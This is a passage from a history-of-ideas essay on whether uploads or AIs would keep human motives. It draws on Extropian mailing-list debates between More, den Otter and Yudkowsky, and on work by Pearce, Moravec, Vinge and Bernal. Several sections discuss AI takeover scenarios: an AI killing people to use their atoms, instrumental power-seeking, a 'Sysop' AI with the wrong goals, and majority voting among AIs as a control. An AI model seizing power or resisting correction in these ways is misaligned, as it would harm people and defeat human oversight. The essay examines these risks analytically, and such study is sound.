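It is hard to know what most Extropians would have changed about themselves. After More gave a talk in August 1997, Sherwood told the list in *self-transformation* (1997) that he had briefly considered a treatment to purge himself of hypocrisy, but decided it wouldn't sell. If he was right, customers might mostly buy changes that made them feel better, whether or not the changes made them easier to live with.

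### Pearce's plan to redesign pleasure and pain

The British philosopher David Pearce wanted a much more thorough change. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, published online in 1995, he argued that people should use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, but he was not a leading Extropian.

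Pearce thought that pain and misery exist because they helped our ancestors' genes to spread, and that this gives us no reason to keep them. He answered the objection that people who are always happy would have no reason to do anything by arguing that motivation needs only differences between states, all of which could be pleasant. In his plan, people would live on what he called gradients of bliss. If a person's mood now runs from −10 to +10 and engineers shifted the range to +20 to +40, burning a hand might feel like +20 and a good dinner like +35. The person would still pull the hand away and look forward to dinner.

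This would keep much of the pattern of human motives, since people could still prefer friendship to loneliness and success to failure. But it might change how strongly they act on some of those preferences. A parent who loses a child today feels nearly unbearable pain, and fear of that pain makes parents watchful. It isn't clear that the prospect of a drop from +35 to +20 would make them as watchful, although a designer could perhaps make the drop feel more urgent without making it hurt.

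Sympathy raises a harder problem, because much of it seems to involve sharing some of another person's distress. Someone who had never suffered might understand suffering only as a fact about other creatures. They might still try to prevent it, just as people who have never had malaria pay for mosquito nets. Pearce was motivated by compassion, an inherited human motive, but his programme would remove part of what seems to produce it.

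Pearce and More also disagreed about who should decide. More left the choice to individuals, while Pearce thought ethics requires abolishing suffering for everybody. Motives in Pearce's future would therefore be more uniform than in More's, and probably further from ours.

### How someone can survive great change

More's and Pearce's views are a problem for the argument that uploads would inherit human motives. If people are free to rewrite their motives and want to, copying a brain determines only what the new mind wants at the start. A perfect upload of a kind person might be kind for a year and then choose to change its motives.

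The Extropians replied that people choose by the values they already have, so those values go on guiding them. More's 1995 doctoral dissertation, which he posted online as *The Diachronic Self* (More, 2014), contains the most careful version of this idea. A member of the Extropians' list, altamira (2000), reported seeing few discussions of such questions in the list's archives, which went back only a few years.

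The dissertation builds on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that a person has no soul or other essence apart from their physical and psychological links over time. Parfit distinguished connectedness, the amount of direct psychological linkage between two stages of a life, from continuity, an unbroken chain of strongly connected stages. A woman of eighty may share few memories or desires with the girl she was at eight, but each day of her life was strongly connected to the next.

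In chapter 3 of *The Diachronic Self*, More (2014) argued that some links matter much more than others, with memories near the bottom and values and long-term projects at the top. He thought that a timid man with no interest in politics who acquired all of Winston Churchill's memories would still be himself. He also thought that a woman who lost her memories but kept her values, projects and dispositions would still be largely the same person.

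To separate values from ordinary desires, More borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Stephen White. Imagine a pill that lets you add, remove, strengthen or weaken any desire that you hold for its own sake. If you set aside all your desires, you would have no reason to prefer one result to another, so you have to judge each desire by the others. An alcoholic's strongest desire may be for a drink, but it conflicts with his wishes to stay healthy, keep his job and be close to his family, so he would remove it. Your values are, roughly, the desires that you would keep and that many of your other desires support.

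This explains how starting motives could guide later changes. More (2014), in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4*, used this idea to answer the philosopher Raymond Martin, who had imagined a safe and painless operation that would exchange your traits for better ones. The more you improved, the more memories of your life you would lose. Martin thought most people would accept, even if they ceased to exist and somebody better took their place. More agreed that many would accept, but thought most of them would survive. He argued that they would lose memories, which matter relatively little, and keep their values, because nobody's idea of a perfect self contradicts the values they used to imagine it.

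More concluded that people can reasonably care about a future self who is very different from them. He asked readers to imagine two futures, several decades away, in which they keep 40% of their present traits. In one, they have shed what they disliked about themselves and gained abilities they wanted. In the other, they have lost their good nature and developed qualities that would make them shudder today. They are equally connected to their present selves in both futures, but most people would sacrifice much more for the first.

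Some of this is true by definition, because More held that a value you would choose to do away with was never really one of your values. It follows that your ideal self keeps them all. He also allowed exceptions, writing that someone who strongly values self-transformation might be willing to give up "even some of our other values" to achieve it. He noted that an ideal self need not be a moral one, since one person may want to become more empathic while another dreams of being more destructive or intimidating. If both succeeded, both would have been true to their starting values.

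### When every step looks like an improvement

The Extropian reply also assumes that if a person's values guide each change, their original values guide the whole series. This assumption can fail, as an invented example shows.

Nora is an uploaded doctor who can adjust her sympathy for strangers. It starts at 100, and she changes it by 5 points at a time. At any moment, she approves of any version of herself whose sympathy is no more than 20 points below its current level, and she would be appalled by anything lower. At the start, she would accept 80 but not 60.

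She first reduces her sympathy slightly for her patients' sake, because their suffering keeps her awake and a tired doctor makes mistakes. At 95 she sleeps better, and at 80 she is an excellent doctor. She is now less affected by individual patients and more interested in research, which could help many more people. By 60 her remaining sympathy often interrupts her work. By 30 she sees it much as the alcoholic saw the craving for a drink, as a leftover desire that conflicts with nearly everything else she cares about. After sixteen reductions she is at 20, and she would let a patient die to get better data.

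Nora approved of every step, and nobody deceived or pressured her. She would have rejected the result at the start, but her standard of what was acceptable moved down with her. If she had kept her original standard, she would have stopped after four steps.

More's limits on change wouldn't necessarily have protected Nora. He thought people can survive only as much change as they can absorb, and he doubted that anybody could lose 40% of their traits every day and remain intact, since only about an eighth of the original traits would be left after four days. This limits the speed of change, so if Nora makes one small change a year, she has plenty of time to absorb it.

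Principles, as More described them, are a better safeguard. He observed that people can slide "bit by bit" from acceptable actions to unacceptable ones when there is no obvious place to stop, and that a principle lets them draw a line in advance. Nora could have resolved never to let her sympathy fall below 80. But once she reached 80, 60 would have seemed acceptable, and she might have dismissed her rule as the excessive caution of her anxious younger self.

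Whether the rule would hold depends on a disagreement between More and White. White thought some desires are unconditional, in that a person wants something to happen whether or not they go on wanting it, and that these should always override other desires. Parfit's example was a young nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants and takes legal steps to make sure it happens even if he grows conservative with age. More thought a rational person keeps every commitment open to revision, including a promise never to lie to friends. White's view would let Nora make her sympathy permanent, while More's would let her reconsider it whenever her other desires gave her a reason to.

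More had good reason to want commitments to stay open. Suppose a boy's village teaches him to hate the people across the river. He trades with one of them, later makes a friend there, and eventually marries into the other village. He approves of every step, though at the start he would have rejected the result with disgust. Few people would say he should have locked in his original values. So Nora's rejection of her later self wouldn't prove that her later self is worse. A method of fixing values that was strong enough to preserve her sympathy could also have preserved the boy's hatred.

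Nora might have refused the first reduction, or installed a lock, if she had seen where it would lead. But More also valued change whose direction nobody can foresee. He wrote that people may care about a future self because they value the process of transformation, even when they have little idea who they will become. Someone with that attitude has less reason to work out where a series of changes will lead before making the first one.

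Drift like Nora's isn't inevitable. More held that desires support each other, and Nora's sympathy might be part of her friendships, her pride in her work and her love for her family. If so, even a small reduction would damage other things she cared about, and she might stop early or turn the setting back up. The danger is greatest when a motive has few others supporting it, or when each reduction also weakens its supports. Nobody in the 1990s could test whether human kindness is usually this vulnerable, because White's pill didn't exist.

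The reasons More gave for benevolence suggest that it might not last in posthumans. In 1998 he wrote that a benevolent person appreciates the value in others, but also that benevolence is more enjoyable than hostility and more likely to bring good treatment in return. The last two are reasons to be kind only while kindness has those benefits. In his dissertation, More discussed a woman called Susan who was scrupulously honest until she was 25 and then began to lie quite often. He thought that if honesty had only ever been her way of showing kindness and getting people to like her, giving it up might change her very little. A posthuman who had been kind for similar reasons, and who no longer needed anything from ordinary people, could likewise give up kindness and still be much the same person by More's measure.

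## Were inherited human drives themselves the danger?

More was content to let people decide which of their motives to keep. Some of his contemporaries thought a powerful mind would be safer without human motives, as Vinge had suggested in his "fang and talon" remark. Moravec wanted people to leave Earth if they grew too powerful. Yudkowsky told the Extropians' list that he would trust an AI over an upload, or even over himself.

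### Moravec's terms for leaving Earth

Moravec planned to make robot companies safe by building laws into them. A person who turned into a robot would have human motives and no such laws, and he thought such a person "could grow into something seriously dangerous". In his 1994 talk, he therefore proposed that people who stayed on Earth could improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan, but only within broad human limits. To go beyond those limits, or to become robots, they would have to give up their legal standing as human beings. They would lose the vote, their income from the robot economy, the protection of the companies' police and the right to live on Earth. In exchange, they would get enough money to set up a comfortable homestead in space, and complete freedom there.

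Moravec preferred this to a total ban. He expected that there would be many subtle ways to become a robot, and thought some people would try them in secret if the law left them no other option, "with potential for very ugly confrontations" when somebody found out. He also wanted built-in laws to limit the powers companies could sell, so a customer couldn't buy a dangerous body.

Moravec would let ordinary people stay, although they have the same drives. He thought that few things a mere human did would be very dangerous in a world full of cheap superhuman robots, which could serve as guards and detectives and even rebuild victims from digital recordings. A man who loses his temper once in ten years may be a good neighbour, but he would be a serious danger if he could destroy a city.

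It is less clear why engineers couldn't build laws into a transformed human too. If they could alter an emigrant's copy to prefer staying, as Moravec suggested, they could presumably also change how it felt about obeying the law. The main obstacle may be moral, because installing obedience in a person overrides what that person already wanted, while building a robot that enjoys obeying takes nothing from anyone. Some people might still accept built-in laws if that let them become robots without leaving Earth. Moravec didn't discuss this option, though it would have given his voters a way to let their transformed friends stay.

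### Den Otter's plan to upload first

Den Otter also thought superhuman power was dangerous, but concluded that he should be among the first to have it. In a message of July 22, 1999, which Yudkowsky quoted the next day, he complained that Yudkowsky wanted to create a superintelligence and just hope it would be benevolent "instead of using our atoms for something more useful". He called this suicidally reckless. He wanted people to concentrate on uploading, and to upload everyone in the project at the same moment once the technology worked. The members would then increase their intelligence at the same pace, so that nobody could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

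Den Otter didn't mind whether the group had 600 members or 6,000. Yudkowsky asked if he meant to upload six million people and keep them synchronised, and put the probability of that at zero. Den Otter replied that so many people were unlikely to want to go first. He thought non-conscious AIs might keep the uploads synchronised for a while, but admitted that sooner or later it would be "every upload for himself".

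Den Otter's reasons were mostly about his own survival. In March 1999 he had written that a rational person would delay the singularity at almost any cost "until he can transcend himself". In July he advised anyone serious about survival to get rich and then be in the first wave of uploads. He allowed that some members of the group might choose to help everyone else later. When Yudkowsky said his first allegiance was not to humanity, den Otter agreed that it shouldn't be, because Yudkowsky's first allegiance should be to himself.

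Den Otter trusted no AI to look after him, so he wanted to be one of the first superhuman minds. His plan might protect his interests even if every upload were completely selfish, provided they were evenly matched, but it would not protect people outside the group in this way.

He expected fellow-feeling to disappear. He thought evolution had given "tribal monkey-men" altruism, bonding and honour because they were weak and had to cooperate, and that any rational superintelligence would discard these traits as soon as it could. More objected that this treats every gain for one person as a loss for another. By the same reasoning, he wrote, we should keep children ignorant so they don't grow up to compete with us. He would welcome a richer Africa for the ideas and goods it would add to the world, and he thought even superintelligent beings should benefit from exchange.

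Den Otter answered by assigning numbers to the value of peers. A mind that could redesign itself could drop the urge for company or make its own, so other minds would be worth 0 to it. They would also use up resources and might attack it, which brought their value down to −1. He thought that economies and societies were for "the weak and limited, like us humans". His argument assumes that one mind could supply itself with everything it could get from others, while More's reply assumes that trade remains worthwhile however powerful a mind becomes. Neither could show which was right, but they agreed that it was better to face a superintelligence from a position of strength. More, who wrote that he wanted to "*become* something better", also preferred amplifying humans to being replaced.

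Den Otter did make one argument on behalf of everybody else, which was that uploading could help humanity and couldn't make things worse. If uploads kept the key parts of their personalities, the "fanatical altruists" among them would protect ordinary humans, and the rest probably wouldn't risk a lethal conflict over it. If they didn't, ordinary humans would be no worse off than they would be with an AI. He put the chance of survival at better than 10% for everyone and up to 50% for the people in the project.

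This is one of the closest anyone on the list came to the argument from inherited motives, but it conflicts with den Otter's other views. If rational minds discard altruism as soon as they can, no fanatical altruists will be left to protect anyone. On his own account of rationality, ordinary humans would have little reason to prefer uploads to an AI.

Yudkowsky thought it much more likely that uploads would change beyond recognition. He also pointed out that den Otter was comparing only the outcomes and ignoring the chance of reaching them. A plan with a slightly better outcome could still be worse if it were much less likely to succeed. Waiting for uploading would give people more time to destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or with nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom), which he expected to arrive before uploading.

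### Selfishness as an evolved emotion

Yudkowsky was not always consistent about human character. On the morning of March 25, 1999, he suggested it was very unlikely that some humans would transcend with their selves intact while others died, asking "If your self is preserved, you wouldn't kill off your fellow humans, would you?" This comes close to assuming that human motives include enough kindness to keep other people safe. Less than three hours later, he wrote that den Otter was "nuts" if he expected Yudkowsky to trust a human. He said he would rather trust Elisson, an AI he was designing, because he knew how its motivational system was supposed to work.

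By July Yudkowsky had a clearer account of what was wrong with human motives. Den Otter expected a superintelligence to give up honour and love but keep selfishness, and Yudkowsky asked why. He described selfishness as an emotion implemented in the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in feeling. He thought it was as arbitrary as honour, and that an AI would have it only if somebody programmed it in.

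Den Otter defended his position by arguing that no mind can do anything unless it survives. Yudkowsky agreed that survival helps with most goals, but denied that this makes it a goal in its own right. Somebody who wants to maximise human pleasure might reasonably die for that cause. Nor is selfishness always necessary for survival. If a gunman with a brain scanner threatened to shoot you unless you suppressed all selfish thoughts, the best way to survive would be to stop being selfish.

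Yudkowsky also argued that achieving a goal requires only that somebody who shares it survives. A doctor's goal of eradicating malaria, for example, depends heavily on her survival if only she can finish the vaccine, but much less if a colleague can finish it. Humans rarely feel this way about their own lives, and Yudkowsky thought evolution explained why.

His argument for altruism as the default was weaker. When den Otter questioned the term, Yudkowsky explained that he meant a system that, even without being given any goals, assumes some choices are better than others and acts on that assumption. Caring specially about oneself would be an extra assumption, he argued, so Occam's razor would leave it out. But Occam's razor is a principle for preferring simpler explanations of the facts, and it doesn't determine what a mind wants. A machine that wanted only to count grains of sand would have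 a very simple goal with no special place for itself, and it would not be altruistic. In March 2000 den Otter raised a related objection, that a mind with no self and no bias would probably "just sit there and do nothing".

Yudkowsky gave a rough estimate of 50% for the chance that superintelligence would be benevolent, since he thought it was 10% on some days and 70% on others. He thought that even a 10% chance was humanity's best hope, though he added that caring about humanity's survival wasn't his job.

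He also distrusted uploads for a reason that had little to do with selfishness. "Human minds are too goddamn messy", he wrote, and they had not evolved to tolerate changes to their architecture. He thought an upload that increased its own intelligence was far more likely than an AI to go destructively insane. If so, choosing a kind person to upload wouldn't be enough, because that person's brain might be no easier to modify safely than anyone else's.

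Den Otter answered that an AI would begin as a flawed human creation, so he saw no reason to trust it more than its programmers. Yudkowsky replied sarcastically that evolution was hardly a more trustworthy designer, especially of a mind that people could upgrade. Both points seem fair, since programmers make mistakes but can plan for upgrades, which evolution never did.

To make upgrades safer, den Otter suggested that an upload could run slow copies of itself, test changes on them, and then delete or merge with them. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed. They might mind very much if uploads inherit a human wish to live. They would also be as clever as the upload running the tests and would know its plans. Den Otter thought somebody might surgically remove the copies' free will, but then they would no longer be reliable test subjects for a mind that still had it.

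### How much did Yudkowsky's preference depend on human drives?

Yudkowsky's main reason for working on AI was timing. If progress continued at the same rate, he expected nanotechnology by 2015, superhuman AI by 2020 and uploading by 2040, with another twenty years before ordinary people could afford it. He feared that a nanotechnology war would wipe out humanity, so he wanted to speed up the earliest development that might prevent this. If uploading had come first, he wrote, he would have been "a big uploading fan" and treated AI as a toy.

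Yudkowsky also did not object to amplifying human intelligence. In *IA projects (was IA vs. AI)* (Yudkowsky, 1999), written when he was 19, he offered brain scans, his genes and permission to grow a clone of him to anyone trying to enhance the human brain directly. He explicitly included China, Saddam Hussein and den Otter, because he thought developing the technology mattered more than who had it. It is hard to reconcile this offer with a belief that human drives are the main danger, because an amplified dictator would have the selfishness that humans evolved and a messy brain, as well as an army.

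Yudkowsky also tried to show that den Otter should prefer AI for purely selfish reasons. He gave den Otter at most a 1% chance of being among the first six people to upload. He put the chance that AIs would be benevolent at 10%, even on a very pessimistic estimate, so he thought working on AI was ten times better. Den Otter asked who would get into a machine that killed its passengers 90% of the time, and Yudkowsky answered that den Otter was offering him something worse.

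The comparison assumes that den Otter could survive only by being one of those six. But Yudkowsky had pointed out a few days earlier that if the first uploads were charitable, it would be much safer to be in the second wave. If there were a 40% chance that the first six would protect everybody else, someone who stayed behind would have about a 40% chance of survival, and uploading would offer better odds than AI. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depended on assuming that the first uploads would probably not be kind, which was part of what he and den Otter needed to settle.

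### A machine to keep uploads from fighting

In December 1999 Yudkowsky offered to upload den Otter's whole group, start them all at once and walk away. Den Otter liked the idea and told him "you can probably be trusted more than most people", but still suspected that Yudkowsky was clever enough to hide something in the source code of any AI he wrote for the job. Den Otter had designed his plan to avoid depending on anybody's goodwill, but it now needed an operator he could trust.

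In March 2000, Yudkowsky considered what a thousand selfish uploads would do. He thought weapons would probably be more effective than defences, so the uploads would fight until only one remained, giving each a 0.1% chance of winning. The winner would get the whole solar system, but Yudkowsky doubted anyone could have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. The uploads would therefore do better to agree on a peace treaty and divide everything equally.

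Somebody would have to enforce the treaty, and the uploads couldn't trust a human judge or committee because human-derived minds aren't transparent or reliable. Yudkowsky concluded that they would end up building an AI to enforce it, which he called a "Sysop" after the system operators who run computer networks. It would act like an operating system for all the other minds, letting them do as they liked except harm one another. If den Otter's group would need such a machine anyway, they might as well help build it straight away.

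This is a strong argument against relying on a balance of power between uploads. If their human motives were trustworthy, they wouldn't need a Sysop, and if their motives weren't trustworthy, uploading everyone together would only postpone conflict. But the argument shows only that selfish uploads would want a trustworthy Sysop. They might not be able to build one, and a Sysop with the wrong goals would be in charge of everyone.

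Den Otter compared living under a Sysop to carrying a prison in your head. He thought the Sysop could malfunction or change its goals at any time. Yudkowsky believed that if the Sysop didn't turn on people in the first few hours, they would be safe forever, because a fast mind would already have settled its basic goals by then. Den Otter replied that a few hours are nothing compared with billions of years. His argument seems stronger, since good behaviour in the first few hours might be weak evidence of what a mind would do in circumstances it had never met.

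He proposed building between three and ten AIs and carrying out only the commands that most of them approved, as some aircraft do with their flight computers. Yudkowsky replied that a good designer could achieve with one mind anything that a group could do. Several computers protect an aircraft when their faults are independent, but if a programmer gives ten AIs the same mistaken goal, they may all vote for the same disaster.

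Den Otter's best argument was that an AI might come to act selfishly without inheriting anything from evolution. To achieve almost any goal, it would need to survive and control its surroundings, and other intelligent beings would reduce that control. Yudkowsky called this reasoning stupid when applied to an AI whose goal was to protect humans, because destroying them would defeat that goal. But he conceded that destroying humans because they threatened "the goal of manufacturing shoes" might be valid logic. An AI's lack of human selfishness therefore offers people little protection unless its makers also give it the right goal.

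### *Creating Friendly AI* and Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky developed his side of the dispute in *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design document that the Singularity Institute published in 2001. He argued that selfishness, resentment and the urge to retaliate are complex adaptations that evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce. Someone who gets punched in the nose feels angry before thinking about it, but an AI without that adaptation would have to work out from its other goals whether hitting back was useful, and it might well decide that it was better to find out what had gone wrong. He thought films in which robots rebel against human oppression were stories about humans.

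The document explains how evolution might bias people's beliefs as well as their wants. In a tribe that argues about who should lead, a man does better if he can persuade others that he will serve the group. People are fairly good at spotting liars, so he is most persuasive when he believes it himself. He may sincerely want to serve everyone and still keep finding good reasons why this requires him to have more food and power. An upload of such a man would be honest when it promised to look after humanity, but neither it nor anyone else would know how far to rely on the promise.

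In 2001, however, Yudkowsky wanted programmers to make friendliness the AI's highest goal rather than rely on altruism to appear by itself. Every other goal, including keeping itself running, would derive from friendliness. The AI would treat what its programmers told it as evidence of what they meant, so it would regard its own goals as possibly mistaken and help people correct them. Human drives would be a problem for such a system mainly because its programmers had them and might accidentally pass on their biases.

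Yudkowsky later gave up the idea that sufficiently intelligent minds would turn out to be good. In a December 2004 message, he wrote that he had been "so mistaken earlier in my life about the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He wondered whether arguing with people on the Extropians' list had caused the mistake, and decided that he would have made it anyway. By the time he argued with den Otter in 1999, he had already moved from certainty to roughly even odds. But he still thought that altruism took less work than selfishness, and he expected it to be "fairly hard to design a 'bad' AI that's a serious threat".

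Yudkowsky now thinks the opposite. In January 2026 he debated the future of AI online with More and two other veterans of the list, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report by a writer who favours developing AI, gives his position as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", which is also the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares. He argued that an AI doesn't have to hate people to kill them, and might want to use their atoms for something else. Den Otter had warned him of this in almost the same words in July 1999.

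Yudkowsky didn't have to abandon his views about human drives to reach this conclusion. He had always said that an AI would lack inherited selfishness, and he now stresses that it would lack inherited kindness too. In March 1999 he had written that he wouldn't trust any mind unless he could see its source code. According to Mindplex, he regards Friendly AI as a failed project because developers now build language models whose inner workings nobody can inspect. By his 1999 standard, he has no more reason to trust these models than he had to trust den Otter.

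Yudkowsky's view of amplification has changed less. He and Soares have suggested making biological humans more intelligent as a possible way out of the danger, though in the debate he was sceptical that people could protect themselves by merging with AI. If he had to choose today, he would apparently prefer very intelligent people, with all their evolved faults, to an AI that companies trained with current methods.

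In a 2016 reply to Yudkowsky on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan had questioned this way of comparing humans with machines. He called it a flimsy objection that AIs aren't "automatically nice", because no species is, and humanity certainly isn't. He expected governments to build some nasty AIs on purpose, but found this no scarier than the nasty governments that already exist. Human error and passion had affected nuclear politics so often that the thought of AIs having a greater role slightly reassured him. Caplan was right that uploads would need to pass the same test as AIs. But a human leader needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, while a superhuman upload or AI might not need anyone.

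### Does power corrupt people or reveal them?

Much of the case against uploads depends on the claim that people become worse when they gain power. In March 2000, Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary reason for this, saying that humans "have evolved to be corruptible". For much of human history, a man who gained power by serving others could have more children if he then served himself. Selection would favour people who were considerate when weak and less so once they could get away with it. They wouldn't have to plan this, since their feelings would change with their position. An AI has no such ancestors, and Yudkowsky thought it no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after women.

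Den Otter suspected that the saying that absolute power corrupts "may not apply just to humans". His argument about survival and control suggests a possible reason, which is that a machine might seize power because power is useful. But that wouldn't be corruption in Yudkowsky's sense, because gaining power wouldn't have changed the machine's goals.

Other parts of our evolutionary history favoured restraint. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that hunter-gatherers typically kept would-be bullies in check by mocking them, disobeying them, driving them out and sometimes killing them. People who could control themselves would have done better in such groups. This makes human nature look less grim but isn't very reassuring about uploads. If people learned restraint partly because their neighbours could gang up on them, evolution would not have prepared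 an upload for a situation in which no group could threaten it.

Psychologists have tried to test whether power makes people less considerate. In a 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to write about either a time when they had power over somebody else or a time when somebody had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their forehead with a marker, either so that it looked right to somebody facing them or so that it looked right from their own point of view and backwards to everybody else. About 33% of the students who had remembered having power drew it from their own point of view, compared with about 12% of those who had remembered being under someone's power.

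The result became popular because it is easy to picture, but the groups were small, and the difference would have disappeared if about half a dozen students had drawn the letter the other way. In 2016 Many Labs 3, a study with more than 3,000 participants, repeated one of the experiments from the same paper and found almost no effect of power. Marianne Schmid Mast and her colleagues had already reported in 2009 that giving people power made them better at judging what others felt. Spending a few minutes remembering a time when they had power therefore doesn't reliably make people worse at seeing another point of view.

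We wouldn't have learned much about how an upload would treat people even from a successful replication. Someone can understand another person's point of view and use it to cheat them, as a skilled con artist does. And researchers can't ethically give a student years of unchecked control over other people's lives.

Yudkowsky relied more on history, in which he thought powerful people had an incredibly bad record. But ambitious and ruthless people are more likely to seek power, so the powerful may have been that way already. In March 1999 he guessed that a large organisation with the first uploading machine would be much more likely to choose Lee Daniel Crocker, an altruistic member of the list, than den Otter. Choosing someone altruistic would help if the wrong people usually pursue power, but much less if power changes whoever holds it, because nobody could find out what it would do to Crocker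 until he had it.

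## Would a mind that kept growing stay recognizably human?

Den Otter and Yudkowsky argued about what uploads would do in a struggle for power. Vinge raised a problem that would remain even if nobody fought for power and everyone was happy with their own character. Near the end of his 1993 paper, he supposed that people had got everything they could hope for from the singularity, including lives as long as the universe allows. He thought that even in this "brightest and kindest world", nobody could live that long without growing into something much larger, and he wondered what such a mind would feel for the person it used to be.

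### The repeating tape loop

Vinge claimed that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". He said the most chilling picture of this he had seen was in a 1967 science-fiction story by Larry Niven. He gave no calculation, and it isn't obvious what such a mind would run out of.

A mind probably wouldn't run out of storage in the few thousand years that Vinge gave it. At the rate of learning that Landauer found, a person would take about 33 million years to fill the 10^15 bits that Moravec allowed for a brain. This estimate is very crude, because a brain must use much of its storage for things other than memories, but it is thousands of times longer than Vinge's figure.

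He may have meant that a person would run out of new things to think and do. Someone who loves chess can keep improving for decades, but after three thousand years they might have had nearly every thought about chess they were capable of. New things would still happen to them, so they wouldn't repeat themselves exactly, but their friends could predict almost everything they said.

The philosopher Bernard Williams had described a similar problem in 1973, using a character from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has been 42 for three hundred years, and everything bores her. Williams thought that anyone with a fixed character would eventually exhaust whatever made their life worth living. If their character kept changing instead, they would find it hard to see why they should look forward to the later person's life.

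Vinge was describing how such a mind would look, which may be very different from how it would feel. A mind that forgot enough could enjoy its favourite novel as much the thousandth time as the first. It would also keep its human motives about as well as any mind could, and its neighbours would know what to expect from it. The loop is therefore a fairly good result for anyone who only wants uploads to stay human, though few people would choose it for themselves.

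Fast uploads would face the problem early. At the thousandfold speed of Moravec's patient, five thousand years of experience take five calendar years.

In his 1998 replies to commentators, Vinge allowed more time, saying he could imagine living a thousand years or even ten thousand. To live a million or a billion, he would have to become "something much, much greater". He added that he didn't object to this, and that the goal of living forever was not quite what it had seemed.

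### Looking back at a smaller self

Vinge worried about how a growing mind would see its past once it had become great enough and looked back: "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" He accepted that the later being would be everything the original was, and vastly more. He thought a single person would have to outgrow their old self much as life outgrew its crystals in Cairns-Smith's story.

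In a post of September 19, 1998, Vinge compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. He granted that one could call the child an enhanced embryo, but hardly anyone feels kinship with the embryo they used to be. Growing up suggests a more hopeful answer, since a woman of forty can do nearly everything she could do at six and much more, and she probably feels some tenderness for the child she was. But growing up is a much smaller change than the one Vinge chose.

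A mind that outgrew humanity could keep all its human memories and review them in detail, whereas an embryo has no thoughts for an adult to remember. Those memories might preserve some sympathy for humans. But adults' fondness for children comes from evolution as well as from having been children themselves, since parents who cared about their children left more descendants. The grown mind would have no such evolved readiness to care about humans unless it kept its parental feelings and came to direct them at us.

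The mind's feelings for its former self matter to everyone else, because ordinary people would be about as limited compared with it as that former self was. If it felt nothing for the human it had been, it probably wouldn't feel much for other humans. Vinge had hoped, a paragraph earlier, that knowledge of our roots would temper injustice, but he didn't explain how to reconcile that hope with the doubt he then raised. More's argument that people survive changes guided by their values doesn't help much either, since someone can remain the same person and still lose their sympathy for others.

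Vinge consoled himself that much of what we value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost. But none of these is a motive, so a mind could keep all three and no longer want anything a human wants.

### Two minds that merge for a day

Vinge thought strongly superhuman beings could grow partly by merging parts of themselves with other minds. He also expected them to enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem at hand, and he thought this would undermine the separate self that ordinary ethics takes for granted. In 1998 he remarked that self-awareness is the most concrete thing in most people's lives, yet it seemed more diffuse and elusive the more closely he examined it.

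He suggested that a new ethics might include rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. People exchange perhaps a few dozen bits a second when they talk, while about 200 million fibres join the two halves of a brain. Such a rule would treat two people in conversation as separate selves and the two halves of a brain as a single self. It becomes hard to apply when people can raise and lower the bandwidth between them within a day.

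Suppose two uploads, Ruth and Sam, work for rival firms and barely know each other. They merge for a day to solve a problem that neither could solve alone. Then they separate, and each keeps both Ruth's and Sam's memories from before the merger.

Self-interest is the easiest motive to follow. Before Ruth and Sam separate, their merged mind has to divide their property, 100 hours of computing time. It has no selfish reason to favour either of them, because it expects to wake up as both. It gives Sam 80 hours because he can make better use of them. The next morning Ruth remembers making this decision and thinking it sensible, but she has only 20 hours and a competitor has 80. Sam didn't cheat her, but she never agreed to the division as Ruth. She is as selfish as she was before the merger, but during the day they were merged, her self-interest included Sam's.

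Ruth had also promised her sister never to tell anyone about the sister's illness, and Sam now knows about it. Ruth may have broken her promise by merging, though there was nobody else present to tell. Sam now remembers loving the sister too, so the sister may have gained a brother she has never met. Each of the two firms has employed somebody who was, for a day, equally loyal to a competitor.

Loyalty means putting some people before others, and each merger adds to the people Ruth puts first. After ten thousand mergers, she might feel goodwill towards almost everyone, which would greatly benefit strangers. Or her loyalty to each person might become so weak that she would no longer make a sacrifice for any of them, including her sister.

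Empathy changes most while Ruth's and Sam's minds are joined. Ruth normally infers Sam's pain from what he says and how he looks, and she feels a little of it herself. The merged mind feels the pain as its own, so it needs no kindness to want the pain to stop. Afterwards Ruth knows very well what it is like to be Sam, and she will probably treat him more gently.

It is harder to guess how she will treat an ordinary person, who can only describe a pain to her at a few dozen bits a second. The merger might convince her that other people's suffering is as real as her own, but it might also make suffering she only hears about seem faint. People outside the network have the most to lose if it does, since they can never share their feelings with her directly.

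### Bernal's mechanized people

The British physicist J. D. Bernal had considered most of this more than sixty years earlier, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He imagined people who live for 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, free to spend their time on dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons then move the brain into a short, rigid cylinder with an artificial blood supply and connect its nerves to telescopes, microscopes, radio receivers and mechanical limbs. The brain lives on for three hundred or perhaps a thousand years. Bernal expected newcomers to find the result "strange, monstrous and inhuman", but he considered it the logical outcome of existing humanity.

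Vinge listed Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* among his sources, but not Bernal. According to the SF Encyclopedia entry *Bernal, J D*, Stapledon acknowledged the influence of Bernal's book in his preface.

Bernal reasoned that if surgeons could connect a nerve to an electrical device, they could connect it to a cell in another person's brain. People would first use these links to think together about shared problems, and some would eventually leave them on permanently. Each mind would keep a certain individuality, because the network of cells inside a brain would be denser than the links between brains. Vinge's idea of using bandwidth to tell self from others is close to this. Bernal also expected a hierarchy, in which some minds would look after the others or specialise in handling sensations. Vinge included a similar arrangement in his worst case, but Bernal regarded it as an ordinary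 division of labour.

Bernal pointed out that the human mind had always evolved together with a body, so changing the body would affect the mind in ways nobody could predict. He thought people would change their bodies anyway, without considering this. He expected the effects to reach all four layers of motive.

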